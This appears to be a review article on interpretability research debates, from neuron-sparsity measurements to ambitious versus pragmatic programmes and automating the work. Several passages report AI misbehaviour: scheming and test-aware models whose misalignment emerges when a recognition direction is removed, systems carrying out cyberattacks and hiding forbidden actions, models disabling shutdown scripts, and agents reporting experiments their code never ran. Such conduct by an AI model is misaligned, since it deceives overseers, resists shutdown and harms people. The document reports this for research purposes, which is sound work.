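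Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles whose function somebody can describe. Tracing a mechanism also requires knowing how neurons work together, and nobody can calculate a model's accuracy from a list of neuron descriptions. In the networks that multiply permutations, accurate descriptions of the neurons did not reveal how they combine. Neuron descriptions also leave out attention heads, which make up the entire indirect-object circuit.

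Some neurons do look like mixtures. *DUNE* (2026) examined three in Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, one to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and one to mathematical notation and everyday prose. A single automatic description of the third still scored 0.93, the highest of the three, so a good score does not guarantee that a neuron responds to one kind of text. The mixing may be an effect of the model's size, since Cammarata expects neurons in small models to have broader functions. Alternatively, each neuron may have a single function that a list of topics does not reveal.

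The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests how well the sparsity result holds in other models. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
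|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure would also look worse under a stricter count. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used. It had not tested the 90% claim either, but was planning a separate study to do so.

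Even if that claim holds up, the number of neurons limits what a person can do with it. To explain a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model and meet the 2.9% limit, a person would have to follow 286,000 active neurons through 62 layers. Understanding 512 neurons was enough to explain the algorithm in the modular addition network.

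## Whether work on small networks leads to explaining large ones

Nobody can follow hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token, so some researchers want to understand small networks completely and work upwards, while others study large models directly and accept partial explanations if these prove useful. Both camps published their positions in the first week of December 2025. By then Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up the more ambitious goal, and Anthropic's moved in the same direction during 2026.

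### The ambitious programmes

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for trying to understand fully how neural networks work. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares testing a model from the outside to finding a bug with print statements. Each experiment gives a few bits of information, and the programmer may never question a wrong assumption about some other part of the program. A debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside the model matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model, which hides its real aims, may pass the same tests as an honest one.

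Gao also expects future AI systems to look very different from today's models. Someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes would break it.

Gao thinks researchers can tell whether they are getting closer to such a distant goal, though a common worry is that they can't. They can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. By Gao's account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them over time. This creates an awkward incentive, because a result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

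Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day. This comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models to have simple circuits. OpenAI doesn't expect to train its most capable models this way. The announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives the aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a theory of how such models work. Gao would start with GPT-1 and use the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2.

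ARC, which released its AlgZoo networks partly in response to this debate, argues that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. A single success after months of expert work would not meet this condition. ARC attributes the neglect of such small models partly to confusion about what "full understanding" means, which its accuracy estimates are meant to clear up.

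### The pragmatic programme

Some of the researchers behind the best-known work on small networks now favour a different approach. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and Bilal Chughtai, who led one of the two teams that studied permutations, wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with six others. Nanda had already described the most ambitious version of the field's goal as probably dead in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin.

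The team was disappointed with how little progress ambitious work had made, including its own. It now starts with a safety problem and picks a proxy task, which is an objective test on a current model that should track progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is making progress.

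Its main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising that it was in a test. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The team got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and didn't need a detailed account of how the model recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of investment in them.

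Google DeepMind draws a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers kept reducing the error with which these networks reproduce a model's activations, but did not know how small the error had to be for any purpose. They learned more by testing their prediction that classifiers built from the learned features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They now want to judge ambitious projects by results on tasks too, but want such projects to continue as "one bet among several".

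On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted substantially towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long focused on breaking models into interpretable components and working out how these interact, and it continues some basic science. One reason for the shift is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the causes need to be investigated. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading their output. Both reasons concern the urgency of safety work, so they are not evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

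### Casper's criticism of toy problems

Casper criticizes how researchers choose what to explain. He calls much of the field "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A team that picks its own network and task can pick ones that suit its methods, and readers don't learn how many others it tried.

His deeper objection is to the tasks themselves. Anyone can write a program for modular addition, so a researcher who studies the network already has a good idea of what they might find. People use neural networks mainly for problems they can't write programs for. In those cases the hard part is coming up with a hypothesis at all, and toy tasks let researchers skip that step.

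Casper had expected his two challenges to last longer than they did, and called the digit classifier a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The transformer affected his outlook more. If the transformer fills gaps between memorised examples, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued, then looking for a neat algorithm like the one for modular addition was a mistake. Casper thinks famous successes encourage a belief that all networks contain such algorithms. He expects very limited progress in thoroughly explaining realistic models on tasks that nobody picked for convenience.

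That is a lot to conclude from one small transformer, especially as another researcher later argued that the transformer does have a coherent method. Casper himself described both challenges as completely toy. His next competition used image classifiers with trojans, which are hidden triggers planted to cause a particular wrong answer. Entrants had to produce pictures to help people identify the trigger from eight options. With the best existing method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

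A reader of Casper's article defended toy problems as a place to develop methods that are not yet good enough for large models. They take few resources, they isolate one difficulty at a time, and researchers can discard whatever fails to scale. Casper accepts exploratory work as such, but thinks it takes up too much of the field's effort and should by now have produced tools that engineers prefer to the alternatives. By 2024 he thought this was just beginning to happen, citing work by Schut and co-workers, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

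### Whether methods carry over

ARC assumes that any method able to explain a large network could also explain a small one. If so, the unsolved 432-parameter network is evidence that nobody has such a method yet.

Smaller networks are not always easier to explain. In a January 2024 update in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic described an attempt to understand small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Without a hidden layer, the analysis was fairly simple, since each pixel raises or lowers the score for each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons seemed inscrutable. The researchers gave up and moved to language models, where they made more progress. They noted that the field had explained parts of sophisticated networks but had achieved little success with the MLP layers of small networks trained on real data.

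How easily a network can be explained may depend more on its design than its size. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99% to 100%, with the same model size and training data. He now thinks the prospects for explaining networks are far better than he had feared. If he is right, difficulty explaining one small network may be weak evidence about a larger one with a different design. ARC could answer that it does not use interpretable neurons as its standard for explaining a network.

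Google DeepMind worries about the opposite, that success on a small network may not mean much. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not list toy models, or even GPT-2 small, as good places to explore, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't occur in the most capable models. It accepts projects on such models if the purpose and test are especially convincing.

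The circles that language models use for addition are the best evidence so far that a finding can carry over from small networks to large ones. Casper's objection still applies, because addition is the kind of task he objects to. The small-first strategy would have stronger support if a method developed on tiny networks explained a large model's behaviour on a task chosen by somebody else. Google DeepMind's position would be stronger if tools developed directly on large models kept solving safety problems while the small networks remained unexplained. Supporters of the ambitious view would probably reply that those tools had never explained the models, and that the lack of an explanation would matter later.

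### Whether partial understanding is enough

Google DeepMind's researchers think that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Nearly all the field's successes involve the clear structure. The researchers are content to leave the rest unexplained, or to put limits on its effects.

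One of their investigations relied on reading a model's written reasoning instead of examining its internals. While solving mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it could finish, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The same fix did not always work on some of OpenAI's coding models, which Google DeepMind could not investigate because they are closed to outsiders. The method also depends on informative written reasoning, and Lindsey argues for looking inside models partly because such reasoning is in decline.

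Partial methods can also leave the central question open. Subtracting a direction made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, but the direction might have included something related to misbehaviour as well as the recognition of tests. In that case, subtracting it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Gao has this kind of case in mind, since a fuller explanation of the direction would settle the matter. One of Gao's supporters adds that developers who use a warning signal to correct a model also give it an incentive to hide the problem from that signal, whereas full understanding might be harder to evade.

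A critic replied to Gao that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer, which is also what makes compact proofs so long. If the ambitious side settles for an answer that is merely more reliable, the critic wrote, it is hard to see how it still differs from the pragmatic side. ARC avoids part of this objection by having an algorithm handle the detail. It also says that partial success could be useful, for example in estimating the probability of rare failures.

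Blind tests could provide evidence for either view. In one that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other teams had to discover it. Teams succeeded with partial methods, but they had access to data that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions were little more than clever searches of that data. Repeated success without access to such documents would favour the pragmatic view. The strongest evidence for Gao's view would be a model that passed every partial test but had a serious planted fault that a more complete analysis then found.

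People also disagree about how science makes progress. A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around practical uses. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford similarly compares AI researchers who see no need for deep theories to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. But Potts also wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy ones. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it.

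### Whether automation removes the limit on labour

In 2023, Casper argued that using large amounts of expert effort to explain toy networks was one of the least scalable ways to work, and that the field should prioritize generating hypotheses automatically. AI agents now do some of this, and Cammarata is optimistic partly because it is possible to run experiments with large numbers of them. Gao's supporter would call a research direction promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work and a great deal of AI labour, even if its results today look very limited.

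Making experiments easier to run doesn't help much if nobody can trust the results. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argues that the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing them. AI agents have reported ablation studies that their code did not contain. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But the checking agents also make mistakes, and researchers do not yet have good tools for evaluating them.

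Results under ARC's strict standard are much easier to grade than descriptions of what a neuron does, because anyone can compare an estimate of a small network's accuracy with the measured figure, without trusting whoever produced the estimate. If agents found a method that passed ARC's test on the 432-parameter network, this would suggest that the amount of human labour required had been a large part of the problem. Labour would not be the obstacle if agents described every neuron in a language model and still could not predict its failures.

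Automation also helps the pragmatic side, since agents can run audits and investigate incidents. It may divide the ambitious side, because ARC would accept an estimate that no person could follow, while Gao's measure of feature quality requires explanations that people can understand.
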